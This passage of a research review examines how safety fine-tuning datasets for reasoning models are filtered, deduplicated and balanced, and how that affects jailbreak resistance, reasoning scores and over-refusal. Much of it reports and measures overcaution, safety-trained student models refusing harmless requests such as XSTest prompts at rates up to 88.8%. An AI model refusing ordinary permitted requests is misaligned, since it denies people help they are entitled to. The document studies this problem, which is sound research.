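*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also selects prompts based on the student's failures, but it trains with reinforcement learning after a short warm-up of supervised fine-tuning on 100 STAR-1 samples. In reinforcement learning, the student writes several responses, a grader scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely.

Their grader, GPT-4o, rewards a response for assessing the risk in the trace, containing nothing harmful, keeping the answer consistent with the trace, and offering useful advice. To estimate a prompt's difficulty, Sun and colleagues have the warmed-up student answer it several times, average the reward, and subtract the result from 1. They drop the easiest 10% of prompts. From the rest they sample with a weight that peaks at the average difficulty d*:

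weight ∝ exp(−(d − d*)² / 2s²)

Here d is the prompt's difficulty and s is the standard deviation of the remaining difficulties. A prompt one standard deviation harder than average gets 61% of the maximum weight, and a prompt two standard deviations harder gets 14%. The rule therefore gives little weight to the hardest prompts, which Gupta and colleagues would rank first.

The difference comes from the training method. SAVeR² scores each response against the others that the student wrote for the same prompt, by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by its standard deviation. If all the responses are equally good or equally bad, the student learns nothing from the prompt, so this kind of reinforcement learning needs prompts on which the student sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. Supervised fine-tuning has no such requirement, because the training response comes from outside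 and changes the student whenever the student assigns it low probability, which can happen even on an easy prompt.

Sun and colleagues report that a student trained on randomly sampled prompts failed to converge, while one trained on the prompts they selected improved steadily. Unlike the probe experiment, this compares the selection directly with random data, and the students were R1 distillations. But the evidence is a single plot of reward during training. The team gives benchmark scores for versions trained without one of three rewards, without the general reasoning data, or without the protection for reasoning ability, but none for the version trained on random prompts. The finished 7-billion-parameter model responded safely to 98.4% of WildJailbreak prompts, up from 53.2%, but it is unknown how much of that gain depends on the selection.

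This result is a reason to check prompt difficulty before reinforcement learning. It is weak evidence for doing so with supervised datasets such as STAR-1 and SafeChain, because the failure that the check prevents comes from comparing a student's responses with one another, which training on those datasets doesn't do.

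## Deduplication and category balancing

Keeping only the prompts a student model fails can still leave hundreds of versions of the same jailbreak. Judges, guard models and difficulty checks don't prevent this because they rate each sample or prompt on its own. Deduplication and balancing compare samples with one another, which helps only if variety matters in addition to the quality of each sample. Wang and colleagues assume that it does, naming diversity as the first of STAR-1's three design principles and citing earlier work in which varied training data helped models with unfamiliar tasks.

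### Three similarity checks

The STAR-1 team collected 529,816 prompts from 18 datasets. Two of them, WildJailbreak and a collection called BeaverTails, supplied about 84% of the total. The pool was bound to contain many repeats, because several of the datasets draw on each other or on the same set of attack prompts published by Anthropic. The team removed them with three checks:

- Shared runs of words (n-grams). The check looks for the same sequence of words in two prompts. The team used runs of 5 or 6 words for large or low-quality datasets and 7 or 8 for small or better ones.
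- Word-frequency similarity (TF-IDF). Each prompt becomes a list of word counts in which rare words weigh more. Identical prompts score 1, and the threshold for removal was 0.6.
- Sentence-embedding similarity. A small language model turns each prompt into a list of numbers, and prompts with similar meanings get similar lists. The threshold here was 0.7.

After all three, 40,961 prompts (7.7%) remained. The paper doesn't report how many each check removed.

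Only the embedding check is likely to match "How can I steal a car?" with "What's the best way to take a vehicle that isn't mine?", because the two prompts have almost no words in common. The word-run check can remove prompts that aren't repeats. "How do I make a fake passport?" and "How do I make a pipe bomb?" share a run of five words, so the strictest setting would treat them as duplicates if one shared run is enough. The strict settings applied to the largest datasets, so deduplication probably also reduced their share of the pool and helped balance the data.

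### Three purposes of deduplication

Deduplication did three jobs for STAR-1, and only the removal of repeated training prompts rests on a claim about training quality.

The checks also removed training prompts that resembled the test sets, using runs of 8 words and the same two similarity thresholds. This does not improve the student, but it is necessary with these sources to keep the measurement valid. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), a study of how late pretraining data affects later safety training, compared its safety corpus with three sets of test prompts and found that 196 of 1,000 BeaverTails prompts overlapped, 185 of them word for word, but only 2 of AdvBench's 520 did.

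Test sets can also contain near-duplicates. *Intent Laundering* (2026) reports that over 45% of AdvBench's prompts are near-identical to another prompt in the set at a similarity threshold of 0.95. A student that learns to refuse one of these prompts gets credit for its near-copies too, and deduplicating the training data doesn't prevent this.

The third purpose of deduplication is to save compute. Each remaining prompt needed a call to GPT-4o for its category, one to R1 for the response and another to GPT-4o for the scores. Processing the whole pool would have taken about 1.6 million calls instead of 123,000. But drawing 41,000 prompts at random would save the same amount of compute, so this saving alone doesn't justify deduplication.

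Whether repeats would have harmed the student depends on how they were distributed. Suppose the pool consisted of 40,961 groups of near-copies, one for each surviving prompt. If all the groups were the same size, a random sample of 1,000 prompts would contain about 12 repeats. If 100 very common groups made up a quarter of the pool, the sample would contain about 165. Deduplication would hardly matter in the first case, but in the second it would make room for many more distinct requests.

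*Similar Models Learn Differently* repeated a safety corpus of 219 million tokens to reach 500 million in its main experiment, and used the corpus only once in a control run. The single pass produced most of the effect, which suggests that repeats mainly waste compute. However, that experiment repeated an entire corpus during pretraining, whereas a repeat in a set of 1,000 samples takes the place of a different sample.

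*Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) argues that safety responses are redundant even when the prompts differ, so more diverse data may have limited effect and the training objective should change instead. STAR-1's checks compared only prompts, before R1 had written any responses. Balancing may do more to vary the responses, because each harm category has its own policy for R1 to cite.

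### The balancing rule

Balancing came at the end, after the score filter had left 2,368 samples. The rule gives each sample a discard score:

discard score = (Nₛ / N) × (N꜀ / N) if both shares are at least average, and 0 otherwise

Here N is the current number of samples, Nₛ is the number from the same source dataset, and N꜀ is the number in the same harm category. Wang and colleagues remove the sample with the highest score, recalculate the shares and repeat until 1,000 remain. They call the score a probability, but the procedure involves no random draw.

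With 18 sources and 8 categories, the average share is 5.6% for a source and 12.5% for a category, if each sample has one category. The counts in this example are invented:

| Sample | Samples from its source | Samples in its category | Source share | Category share | Discard score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 800 (crime) | 38.0% | 33.8% | 0.128 |
| B | 400 | 800 (crime) | 16.9% | 33.8% | 0.057 |
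| C | 900 | 250 (privacy) | 38.0% | 10.6% | 0 |
| D | 60 | 800 (crime) | 2.5% | 33.8% | 0 |

The rule removes sample A first. Sample C stays for now because its category is smaller than average, even though its source supplies more than a third of the data, and sample D stays because its source is small. The rule therefore removes only samples whose source and category are both common. Samples with the same source and category have the same score, and the paper doesn't explain how the team chose among them.

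The rule can only remove samples, so it can't fill a category that started with too few. Suppose 20 of the 2,368 top-scored samples concern intellectual property. They make up only 0.8% of the set, so the rule removes none of them, and they become 2.0% of the final 1,000. An even split across categories would need 125. At the pool's average pass rate of 5.8%, getting 125 would take about 2,160 prompts on intellectual property, and more if R1 writes worse traces about it.

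Wang and colleagues say STAR-1 is still uneven because they put quality first, and some categories and sources had few samples with full marks. A dataset builder could accept lower scores in rare categories, but this would help only if a medium-quality sample of a rare harm improves the model more than another excellent sample of a common one. Collecting more prompts for rare categories before generating any responses would avoid the trade-off.

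Balancing also discards expensive data, since it removed 1,368 samples that had earned full marks from GPT-4o.

### The missing ablations

The STAR-1 paper doesn't report results for a student trained without deduplication or for one trained without balancing. Its ablations cover the reasoning traces and the judge score, but not diversity. The final dataset is more evenly distributed than the 41,000 samples before filtering, but that comparison includes the effect of the score filter, and a more even dataset isn't necessarily better.

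Balancing may account for part of the benefit that Wang and colleagues attribute to the score. They balanced the top-scored set, and if they didn't balance the medium-scored one, the two sets differ in variety as well as quality.

No published ablation on safety traces appears to isolate deduplication or category balancing. Later studies have tested other components. Zhang and colleagues varied the teacher, the number of samples, the benign data and the learning rate. Sun and colleagues examined difficulty, rewards, mixed data and a method for protecting reasoning ability.

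Balancing would be easy to test. A builder could train one student on all 2,368 top-scored samples, another on a random 1,000 of them and a third on the balanced 1,000. The larger set is worth testing because In and colleagues found that more samples can greatly reduce over-refusal. Deduplication would take more work to test because R1 never answered the rejected prompts. The control would still have to exclude prompts that resemble test prompts, or the comparison would also measure leakage.

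### Balanced sampling of safety answers

The closest controlled test of category balancing uses ordinary answers without reasoning traces. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20,000 general instruction samples plus 50 to 1,000 safety examples from a pool of 2,483. They chose the safety examples at random, in equal numbers from each harm category, or in equal numbers from each category using only refusals of harmful requests. The table gives attack success rates in percent on SALAD-Bench, a large set of harmful prompts, with the paper's confidence intervals for the first two methods.

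| Safety examples | Random | Balanced | Balanced, refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.7 ± 2.5 | 49.5 ± 1.8 | 46.9 |
| 100 | 38.7 ± 3.3 | 37.1 ± 4.5 | 31.4 |
| 150 | 27.4 ± 3.7 | 23.4 ± 1.1 | 20.4 |
| 250 | 14.4 ± 2.1 | 13.3 ± 1.9 | 11.9 |
| 350 | 10.5 ± 1.4 | 10.7 ± 0.8 | 9.8 |
| 500 | 8.7 ± 0.9 | 8.4 ± 0.6 | 7.8 |
| 1,000 | 7.1 ± 0.9 | 6.4 ± 0.6 | 6.3 |

Balanced sampling did better at six of the seven sizes, but by only 1.3 points on average, and the intervals overlap at every size. The team highlights the result for 150 examples, where the gap was widest. Keeping only refusals lowered attack success by a further 2.0 points on average, so that choice mattered somewhat more than balancing.

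Balancing also made the results more consistent, with a narrower interval at six of the seven sizes. This helps a builder who will draw only one set, because a random draw can miss a category. The test may understate the benefit at 1,000 examples, since at that size the balanced and random sets each contain 40% of the pool and must overlap heavily.

The team also tried selecting the examples closest to the centre of each category, which tend to resemble one another. This beat random sampling with up to 150 examples but did worse with 250 or more. With 1,000 examples, attack success was 8.7%, compared with 7.1% for random sampling. Variety within a category may therefore matter more as the set grows, though the team ran this method only once at each size.

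### Selecting preference pairs for coverage

Zhang, Nian and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test of variety in *DOG-DPO*. They pooled 259,000 preference pairs from five safety datasets and selected 30,000 of them (11.6%). Each pair has one prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected answer. Direct preference optimization trains the model to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

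To compare pairs, the method takes a model's internal representation of the preferred answer and subtracts that of the rejected one. The result is a direction in which training would push the model, and two pairs with the same direction teach nearly the same thing. The method then builds the set one pair at a time, favouring strong signals that differ from those already chosen. For two pairs with strengths q₁ and q₂ and similarity K, the quantity it tries to increase is the logarithm of:

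q₁² × q₂² × (1 − K²)

Two dissimilar pairs, each with a strength of 1, and a similarity of 0.1 score 0.99, while two near-duplicates, each with a strength of 1.5, and a similarity of 0.95 score only 0.49. The method therefore ranks the weaker but more varied pairs higher.

The team tested a version that ranks pairs by strength alone, which nearly isolates the effect of variety. The table gives robustness, which is 100% minus the average attack success rate on four benchmarks.

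| Model | Pairs selected | Random | Strength only | Strength and variety | All 259,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 10,000 | 67.9 | 72.7 | 76.5 | 74.4 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 30,000 | 69.2 | 76.9 | 77.3 | 74.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 10,000 | 81.0 | 90.8 | 95.6 | 97.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 30,000 | 81.1 | 96.1 | 96.6 | 97.7 |

Selecting for variety added about four or five points with 10,000 pairs but at most half a point with 30,000. The team attributes differences of up to 1.5 points elsewhere in its experiments to random variation between runs, so the gain at 30,000 is too small to distinguish from that variation. At both sizes, most of the improvement over random selection came from ranking by strength.

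The results also depend on how the method measures strength. In a separate test, selecting only by a different strength score raised attack success on WildJailbreak from 10.5% to 25.5% because the chosen pairs were too similar. Variety may therefore help most when the score favours one kind of sample.

The team also tested a simpler clustering method, which is closer to category balancing. With 30,000 pairs, its attack success rate was lower than random selection's by 5.7 points on Gemma and 8.7 points on Llama 3.2 3B. On Llama 3.1 8B, attack success averaged 5.7% with clustering, 5.3% with random selection and 2.2% with the full method.

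These results support selecting for variety when the set is small compared with the pool, as STAR-1's is. But they come from preference training, which learns from the contrast between two answers, while STAR-1 gives the model only one response to imitate. The models didn't write reasoning traces, and even the smaller selection was ten times the size of STAR-1. Li and colleagues report that selecting for coverage was essential in their ablations, also on models that don't write traces.

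### Variety after a quality score

Balancing a dataset by topic may not correct the skew that a quality score introduces. In *Online Data Selection Is Implicit Alignment*, Zeng, Yang and Yang (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 10% of a general pool of about 300,000 samples. Selecting for quality favoured long answers by a factor of 1.68 and refusal phrases by a factor of 1.47, and the model refused 85.1% of harmful requests, compared with 81.2% after training on random data. Selecting for diversity left the mix nearly unchanged, and the model refused 82.3%.

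Adding topic balance to the quality score reduced the overall change in behaviour, measured against random selection, from 0.36 to 0.29. Balancing topic, style and refusals together reduced it to 0.13. STAR-1's rule resembles the topic-only version, since it balances categories and sources but not the style of the responses GPT-4o preferred. These numbers are harder to interpret than the refusal rates. Their scale is puzzling, because under the paper's formula with equal weights, a value below 1 is smaller than ordinary variation between training runs.

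The best evidence on variety among reasoning traces comes from mathematics. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) trained models on varied solutions selected from three public collections and tested them on competition problems. These models scored 4.9 to 18.5 points higher than models trained on similar solutions. Compared with random selection, which is the fairer baseline, the relative gain was 1.2% to 10.8%. Varied traces may not be necessary for teaching a model to refuse harmful requests, since In and colleagues made student models safer with traces that all had the same structure.

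## Does filtering change over-refusal?

Most of the ablations so far measured only how students respond to harmful requests, so they can't show whether a filter also makes students refuse harmless requests. A safety dataset could cause over-refusal because its filter favours refusals, or because it has too few harmless prompts for the student to learn when to help. These causes are hard to separate because some filters also remove prompts from the dataset.

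### RealSafe-R1 and its refusal check

Zhang and colleagues built RealSafe-R1's training data from direct harmful requests in PKU-SafeRLHF and jailbreaks in JailbreakV-28k. They tried giving R1 written safety policies, as STAR-1 did, but R1 sometimes avoided a rule by assigning the request to a more lenient category. They therefore chose prompts with clearly unacceptable intentions. They told R1 to refuse explicitly if it found an obvious risk, and otherwise to do what the user asked. They then removed every response without an explicit refusal, which left 10,000 samples with direct requests and 5,000 with jailbreaks.

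Training on these samples lowered the harm score on StrongREJECT's plain prompts to 0.00 at all five model sizes, but it also made the students refuse many harmless requests. The table shows XSTest results in percent. The last two columns give the refusal rate on unsafe prompts minus the rate on safe prompts, so a high number means the student tells the two apart.

| Student | Safe prompts answered in full, before | Safe prompts answered in full, after | Safe prompts refused, after | Unsafe prompts refused, after | Difference before | Difference after |
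|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 78.4 | 18.4 | 72.0 | 85.5 | 17.5 | 13.5 |
| 7B | 90.0 | 9.6 | 88.8 | 98.0 | 27.1 | 9.2 |
| 8B | 90.8 | 56.8 | 35.6 | 87.0 | 17.7 | 51.4 |
| 14B | 94.0 | 74.8 | 23.6 | 87.0 | 19.7 | 63.4 |
| 32B | 94.0 | 79.2 | 18.8 | 81.0 | 21.7 | 62.2 |

The team calls this "a slight increase in refusals on safe inputs" and cites the 8B student, whose full compliance fell by 34 points. The 7B student's fell by 80 points. The change was smallest at 32B, but the refusal rate on safe prompts still roughly quadrupled from 4.8%. For example, the 32B student refused to answer "How do I best execute a risky plan?"

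The three larger students became much better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, but the two smallest became worse. The 7B student refused nearly everything on XSTest, so its perfect StrongREJECT score is weak evidence that it recognizes harm.

The RealSafe-R1 paper suggests that the lack of harmless training data may be the cause of the over-refusal. The refusal check could have made that lack worse, because R1 was allowed to answer when it saw no clear risk, and the check would have deleted those answers. Some were surely harmful, but others may have been sensible replies to borderline requests. The paper doesn't report how many responses the check removed or include a student trained without it, so the check's effect on over-refusal is unknown.

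A clean test would keep the same prompts and instruction and replace the refusal check with a guard model, which would still remove dangerous answers but keep safe, helpful ones. If over-refusal fell, the refusal check would be partly responsible, but if it stayed the same, the prompts would be the more likely cause.

### STAR-1's missing harmless prompts

STAR-1's judge doesn't require a refusal, and its written policies allow other responses, such as factual background for a question about hate speech in an academic context. But models trained on STAR-1 also over-refuse, and a different filter may have contributed.

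Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the deduplicated prompts into eight categories of harm. Prompts that fitted none were labelled "Other" and left out. The team says this group contained harmless prompts and borderline ones, such as political controversies that countries treat differently. The group may have been large, because WildJailbreak supplied about half of the raw pool and includes benign prompts as well as harmful ones. The category check therefore removed the prompts that could have taught a student model when not to refuse.

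To reduce over-refusal, the team later had GPT-4o rewrite each of STAR-1's 1,000 harmful prompts as a harmless one with similar wording. For example, "How to break into a house?" might become "How to break into a locked Excel spreadsheet?" R1 answered the new prompts, and GPT-4o graded each sample from 1 to 5 on safety, quality of reasoning and willingness to answer. The team kept the 915 samples that scored 5 on all three.

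They then trained students on STAR-1 plus 100, 500 or all 915 of these samples. They plot results for each amount, but in the text they give only averages over two students, without saying for which amount. These must be the 7B and 8B students, because the starting averages match their earlier scores. On average, the non-refusal rate on XSTest's safe prompts rose from 68.9% to 78.1%, the safety rate fell from 94.0% to 90.3%, and reasoning accuracy went from 56.3% to 57.2%.

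Adding harmless samples reduced over-refusal by about 30%, but also lowered safety by 3.7 points. The samples might have helped more if they had been less obviously innocent. The team told GPT-4o to write requests that wouldn't appear suspicious. In their published example, it turned a request to email a virus to a boss into a request to email the boss a link with computer security tips. XSTest's safe prompts sound dangerous, so a student model may need training on harmless questions that also sound dangerous to do well on them.

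The filter on the harmless samples removes refusals and keeps helpful answers, the reverse of RealSafe-R1's check. It discarded only 85 of the 1,000 samples, and Wang and colleagues didn't train a student on the full set to see whether that mattered. A guard model would be a poor substitute because it would pass refusals of harmless requests, which contain nothing unsafe. A compliance check is the logical choice here, though its benefit is untested.

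### Similar over-refusal from very different datasets

If the quality filter were the main cause, datasets with very different quality controls should produce very different over-refusal rates. In and colleagues measured how often all five R1 distillations refused XSTest's safe prompts after fine-tuning on each of several 1,000-sample datasets. One dataset, which Huang and colleagues released in 2025, replaces each reasoning trace with a stock line such as "I should not answer this question." The last column shows results for the dataset that In and colleagues built from random SafeChain prompts and a fixed trace structure. All figures are percentages.

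| Student | No safety training | SafeChain, 1,000 samples | Stock refusals | STAR-1 | Fixed structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 2.0 | 2.8 | 72.4 | 64.0 | 69.6 |
| 7B | 0.0 | 0.4 | 29.2 | 30.0 | 31.6 |
| 8B | 0.4 | 0.8 | 18.8 | 21.2 | 14.0 |
| 14B | 0.8 | 0.0 | 14.8 | 10.4 | 20.8 |
| 32B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 15.6 | 9.6 | 11.2 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.8 | 30.2 | 27.0 | 29.4 |

STAR-1's judge discarded about 94% of its candidates and stock refusals need no judge, yet their average over-refusal rates are only three points apart. Both datasets, like the fixed-structure one, consist mostly or entirely of refusals of harmful requests. More than half of the requests in SafeChain are harmless, and models trained on it almost never refuse a safe prompt.

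These are finished datasets that differ in many ways, so the pattern is only suggestive. SafeChain's students still complied with most harmful prompts, so their low over-refusal may also reflect having learned little about refusing anything. In et al. attribute the low rate to a reasoning habit that prioritizes solving the request, whether or not it is harmful.

Over-refusal falls steeply as student models get larger. A change of filter that looks important at 1.5 billion parameters might matter little at 32 billion, where even the model trained on the worst of these datasets refused about one safe prompt in six.

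Other groups find the same ordering but different levels. Zhang, Chen and colleagues, who train students to verify the safety of answers, report the share of safe XSTest prompts that students answer in full. At 7B, it was 90.8% without safety training, 98.0% with SafeChain and 77.2% with STAR-1. At 14B, it was 95.6%, 99.6% and 94.0%, so STAR-1 lowered the share by 1.6 percentage points, compared with 13.6 at 7B.

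Zhang, Loye and colleagues tested the released STAR-1 and RealSafe-R1 models on 150 of XSTest's safe prompts. At 7B, STAR-1 refused 34.0% of them and RealSafe-R1 refused 36.0%. At 32B, the rates were 12.4% and 16.0%. STAR-1 was trained on 1,000 samples that had received top marks from a judge, and RealSafe-R1 on 15,000 that had only passed a refusal check. The stricter filter and smaller set made little difference to over-refusal.

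The 36.0% that Zhang, Loye and colleagues found in the only outside test is still a lot of over-refusal, but it is far below the RealSafe-R1 team's own figure of 88.8% for its 7B model. Grading differences alone are unlikely to explain the gap, because the two groups roughly agree at 32B (16.0% and 18.8%). The RealSafe-R1 team sampled several responses per prompt at a moderate temperature, while Zhang, Loye and colleagues always took the model's most likely next word and tested fewer prompts. The released weights may also differ from those in the paper.

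### Changing only the harmless samples

The best controlled evidence on the mix of prompts comes from In and colleagues, who varied the number of harmless samples in their 1,000-sample dataset without changing how they wrote the traces. In the table, harmful compliance is the average over six sets of harmful prompts, and over-refusal is the refusal rate on XSTest's safe prompts, both in percent.

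| Harmless samples | Harmful compliance, 7B | Over-refusal, 7B | Harmful compliance, 8B | Over-refusal, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3 | 84.4 | 1.6 | 84.8 |
| 10 | 5.6 | 78.0 | 2.1 | 52.0 |
| 50 | 11.2 | 51.6 | 3.7 | 25.2 |
| 100 | 14.3 | 31.6 | 4.8 | 14.0 |
| 500 | 73.4 | 2.0 | 73.8 | 0.8 |

When trained with no harmless samples, both students refused about 85% of safe prompts. The harmful samples had not been filtered for quality, so over-refusal this high can occur without a strict quality filter. Adding ten harmless samples cut the 8B student's refusal rate by a third. The refusal check in RealSafe-R1 therefore looks more important, because even a few helpful answers among thousands of refusals might have changed the student's behaviour.

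The first harmless samples added the least harmful compliance for each point of over-refusal they removed. For the 8B student, the first 50 reduced over-refusal by 60 points and raised harmful compliance by 2. Going from 100 to 500 reduced over-refusal by another 13 points but raised harmful compliance by 69. For the 7B student, harmful compliance rose more per point of over-refusal removed, and the increase per point was again by far the largest between 100 and 500 samples. The best amount may lie within that range, where In and colleagues tested no intermediate amounts.

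They also varied the size of the whole dataset. With 500 samples, the 7B student refused 71.6% of safe prompts and the 8B student refused 22.0%. With 3,000, both refused 2.4%. If the larger set kept the same proportions, it had about 300 harmless samples, but safety didn't collapse as it did with 500 harmless samples in the 1,000-sample set. At 7B, over-refusal was similar for these two sets (2.4% and 2.0%), but harmful compliance was 10.4% with the larger set and 73.4% with the half-harmless one.

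In and colleagues think that a larger set gives the student a wider variety of harmful and harmless requests, which helps it tell them apart. More samples also mean more training steps, and a student trained for too few steps may not have fully learned the new behaviour. Either way, a builder who filters harmful and harmless prompts down to 1,000 samples may give up the easiest way to reduce over-refusal. Keeping more samples would probably help only if some of them are harmless. When Zhang, Loye and colleagues increased the harmful samples from 100 to 1,000, over-refusal rose slightly.

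Zhang, Loye and colleagues also trained the 7B student with and without the 100 harmless samples that accompany the 1,000 safety samples in their standard training set. Over-refusal was as high as 54.7% without the harmless samples and between 6.7% and 12.0% with them, for what appear to be the same three sets of safety samples, whose traces came from the improved instruction, the short format and the template. The average attack success rate was 1.3% to 2.0% without the harmless samples and 4.0% to 7.3% with them. Each average covers 150 responses, so adding the harmless samples raised the number of unsafe responses from 2 or 3 to between 6 and 11.

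In both experiments, adding about 100 harmless samples reduced over-refusal far more than switching quality filters did in any published comparison. Gupta and colleagues found the same pattern in chat models, where harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones changed refusal rates much more than the choice of hard prompts did.

### The RealSafe-R1 instruction with harmless samples added

Zhang, Loye and colleagues used the RealSafe-R1 team's instruction with the same teacher, but trained on 1,000 samples plus the 100 harmless ones. Their 7B student refused 5.3% of safe prompts, compared with 36.0% for the released RealSafe-R1 model on the same test. At 32B, the rates were 4.7% and 16.0%.

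It is tempting to credit the whole gap to the harmless samples, but several other things changed:

- **Set size and training.** RealSafe-R1 has 15,000 samples, and one pass in batches of 128 takes about 117 update steps. The smaller set takes about 23 steps per pass in batches of 48. A student that sees 15,000 refusals in a row has more opportunity to learn to refuse everything.
- **Harmful prompts.** The smaller set puts every harmful question inside a jailbreak template. RealSafe-R1 has mostly direct requests, which look more like XSTest's short questions. Its students may therefore have learned to refuse short, alarming questions in general.
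- **Filter.** Zhang, Loye and colleagues screened their samples with ReasoningShield, which keeps safe answers that aren't refusals. The RealSafe-R1 team kept only refusals.
- **Source of the harmless prompts.** All 100 came from XSTest itself, and the test used the other 150 safe prompts.

The last difference probably does the most to make the result look good. The 150 test prompts were new to the student, but XSTest's safe prompts follow a small number of patterns, such as words with a second, violent meaning. A student trained on "How do I kill a Python process?" has an advantage on a question about killing the lights. The low rates show that the student learned these patterns, but they don't measure how often it would refuse a nurse asking about overdoses or a novelist asking about poisons.

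The ablation of harmless data by Zhang, Loye and colleagues has the same problem, so the drop from 54.7% may overstate what 100 harmless samples would do in general. In and colleagues' results are more reassuring because their harmless prompts came from SafeChain and the drop was still large. STAR-1's harmless variants also came from outside XSTest, but their effect was much smaller. Similarity between the harmless training prompts and the test prompts could explain some of this variation, but the studies also wrote their traces differently.

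A fairer test would draw the harmless training prompts from one source and measure over-refusal on several others. Gupta and colleagues did something close to this when they measured refusals on three sets of harmless prompts. The refusal rates differed greatly between prompts that only looked harmful and plain requests.

### How much the responses matter

Over-refusal depends on the responses in the training set as well as the prompts. In the main experiment by Zhang, Loye and colleagues, every training set had the same 100 harmless samples, so differences between sets came mostly from the responses to harmful prompts. Averaged over four student models, over-refusal was 1.9% with R1's default traces and between 4.8% and 9.4% with the other kinds of response. Changing the teacher had a similar effect. With the improved instruction, the 7B student refused 6.7% of safe prompts after learning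 from R1 and 13.3% after learning from Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The wording of the trace can matter as much. The 7B student's over-refusal fell from 31.6% to 20.4% when In and colleagues rephrased the fixed line that ends their traces for harmful prompts, without changing its meaning. Using a different model to write the one-sentence judgement of harm gave rates between 23.6% and 30.4%.

A filter that selects among responses could plausibly change over-refusal by several points. STAR-1's judge, for instance, might raise it by favouring firm refusals over careful partial answers. No published comparison measures this effect, and a single run could easily miss it, since rewording one sentence changed the 7B student's over-refusal rate by 11 points. Changing the number of harmless samples shifted the same student's rate by more than 80 points.

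### Correcting over-refusal after fine-tuning

Zhang, Chen and colleagues show that safety training doesn't have to cause over-refusal. Their verification training includes no examples of refusing a user, and the resulting students fully answered 89.6% of XSTest's safe prompts at 7B, 92.0% at 8B and 98.0% at 14B. The 7B and 8B students scored 1.2 and 4.0 points below the untrained students, while the STAR-1 students scored 13.6 and 9.2 points below. The verification-trained students also resisted jailbreaks better than the STAR-1 students.

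The team then continued training with reinforcement learning. The student earned a reward if its answer was safe and, for harmless prompts, not a refusal. About half of the safety prompts were harmless, and the team added 3,000 mathematics problems to preserve the student's reasoning ability.

Further training with a reward on a half-harmless mix of prompts improved both compliance and safety in the STAR-1 students. At 7B, full compliance with safe prompts rose from 77.2% to 89.6%, and attack success on WildJailbreak fell from 30.0% to 8.8%. At 8B, compliance rose from 86.8% to 93.6%, and attack success fell from 18.4% to 0.8%. A half-harmless mix had ruined safety in the supervised experiment by In and colleagues, but it did not here, presumably because the reward penalized unsafe answers to harmful prompts throughout training.

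The supervised data still affected over-refusal after reinforcement learning. Students that had started from STAR-1 complied with fewer safe prompts than students that had skipped supervised safety training and received the same reinforcement learning. The rates were 89.6% and 93.6% at 7B, and 93.6% and 98.8% at 8B. Over-refusal learned from harmful prompts is therefore easier to avoid by adding harmless samples at the start than to remove completely afterwards.

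## Does filtering protect reasoning ability, and do the differences exceed the noise?

Safety training usually changes reasoning scores by only a few points, far less than it changes over-refusal. Differences that small can come from chance, because benchmarks have a limited number of questions and the same model would score slightly differently on a similar set. A comparison of filters is informative only if the difference in reasoning scores is clearly larger than this chance error.

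### How precise the averages are

The standard error measures the typical size of the chance error. For a student that succeeds on a share p of n independent questions, it is:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

After training on STAR-1's top-scored set, the 7B student responded safely to 87.6% of WildJailbreak's 250 prompts. The standard error is √(0.876 × 0.124 / 250), or 2.1 points. It is 0.6 points on StrongREJECT, 1.4 on JBB-Behaviors and 1.7 on WildChat. Wang and colleagues report the plain average of the four benchmarks, so the errors combine like this:

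¼ × √(0.6² + 1.4² + 1.7² + 2.1²) ≈ 0.8

The same calculation gives 0.9, 1.2 and 1.5 for the other three models in the judge-score ablation. The standard error of a gap between two models is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. If there were no real difference, a gap of more than two standard errors would appear about one time in twenty.

| Comparison | Student | Gap in points | Standard error of the gap |
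|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, top against medium scores | 1.5B | 14.3 | 1.7 |
| Safety, top against medium scores | 7B | 9.4 | 1.4 |
| Safety, 40,000 against 1,000 SafeChain samples | 1.5B | 5.2 | 2.3 |
| Safety, 40,000 against 1,000 SafeChain samples | 7B | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| Reasoning, top against medium scores | 1.5B | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| Reasoning, top against medium scores | 7B | −0.3 | 2.9 |
| Reasoning, STAR-1 against no safety training | 7B | −3.0 | 3.0 |

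The judge score's effect on safety is seven or eight standard errors from zero. It also holds on most individual benchmarks. The effect is weakest on JBB-Behaviors with the 7B student, where the difference between 98 and 92 safe responses is barely two standard errors.

The reasoning comparison is too noisy to detect small effects. Its average covers five benchmarks, and AIME 2024, with only 30 problems, contributes about three quarters of the squared error. One AIME problem changes the average by 0.67 points. For the 7B student, the data are consistent with any effect of the filter from a loss of about six points to a gain of about five and a half. STAR-1's average loss of 1.1 points over five model sizes has a standard error of about 1.3, so the true loss may be zero.

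MMLU-Pro is a much more precise test, because with 12,102 questions the standard error of a gap is only 0.6 points. The top-scored set beat the medium set by 0.4 points at 1.5B and 0.7 at 7B, so any effect of the score on these questions is very small. Safety training did lower the smallest student's accuracy, by 1.3 points after the top-scored set, 1.7 after the medium set and 2.4 after all of SafeChain. The 7B student lost 1.9 points with 1,000 SafeChain samples but only 0.6 with 40,000, which is hard to explain except as variation between training runs. However, MMLU-Pro is multiple-choice, so it might miss damage to long traces.

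### When answers are not independent

These sums treat every answer as independent, which is wrong in two ways that pull in opposite directions.

The two students in a comparison answer the same prompts, and a prompt that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other, so a paired test, which counts only the prompts on which they differ, gives a smaller error. On WildJailbreak, the 7B student gave 219 safe responses after training on the top-scored set and 185 after training on the medium set. If the 185 prompts were all among the 219, the standard error of the gap would be 2.2 points instead of 3.5. Latif and colleagues used paired tests for their thinking-mode experiment. Wang and colleagues could do the same using only their stored responses.

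Similar prompts make the error larger. If many jailbreaks share a template, a student that resists one will probably resist the rest, so 250 prompts may carry only as much information as 100 independent ones. This could matter for small gaps, but the 7B student's 9.4-point safety gap would shrink to two standard errors only if the effective sample size were one-eleventh of the number of prompts.

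### Attack tests with 50 questions

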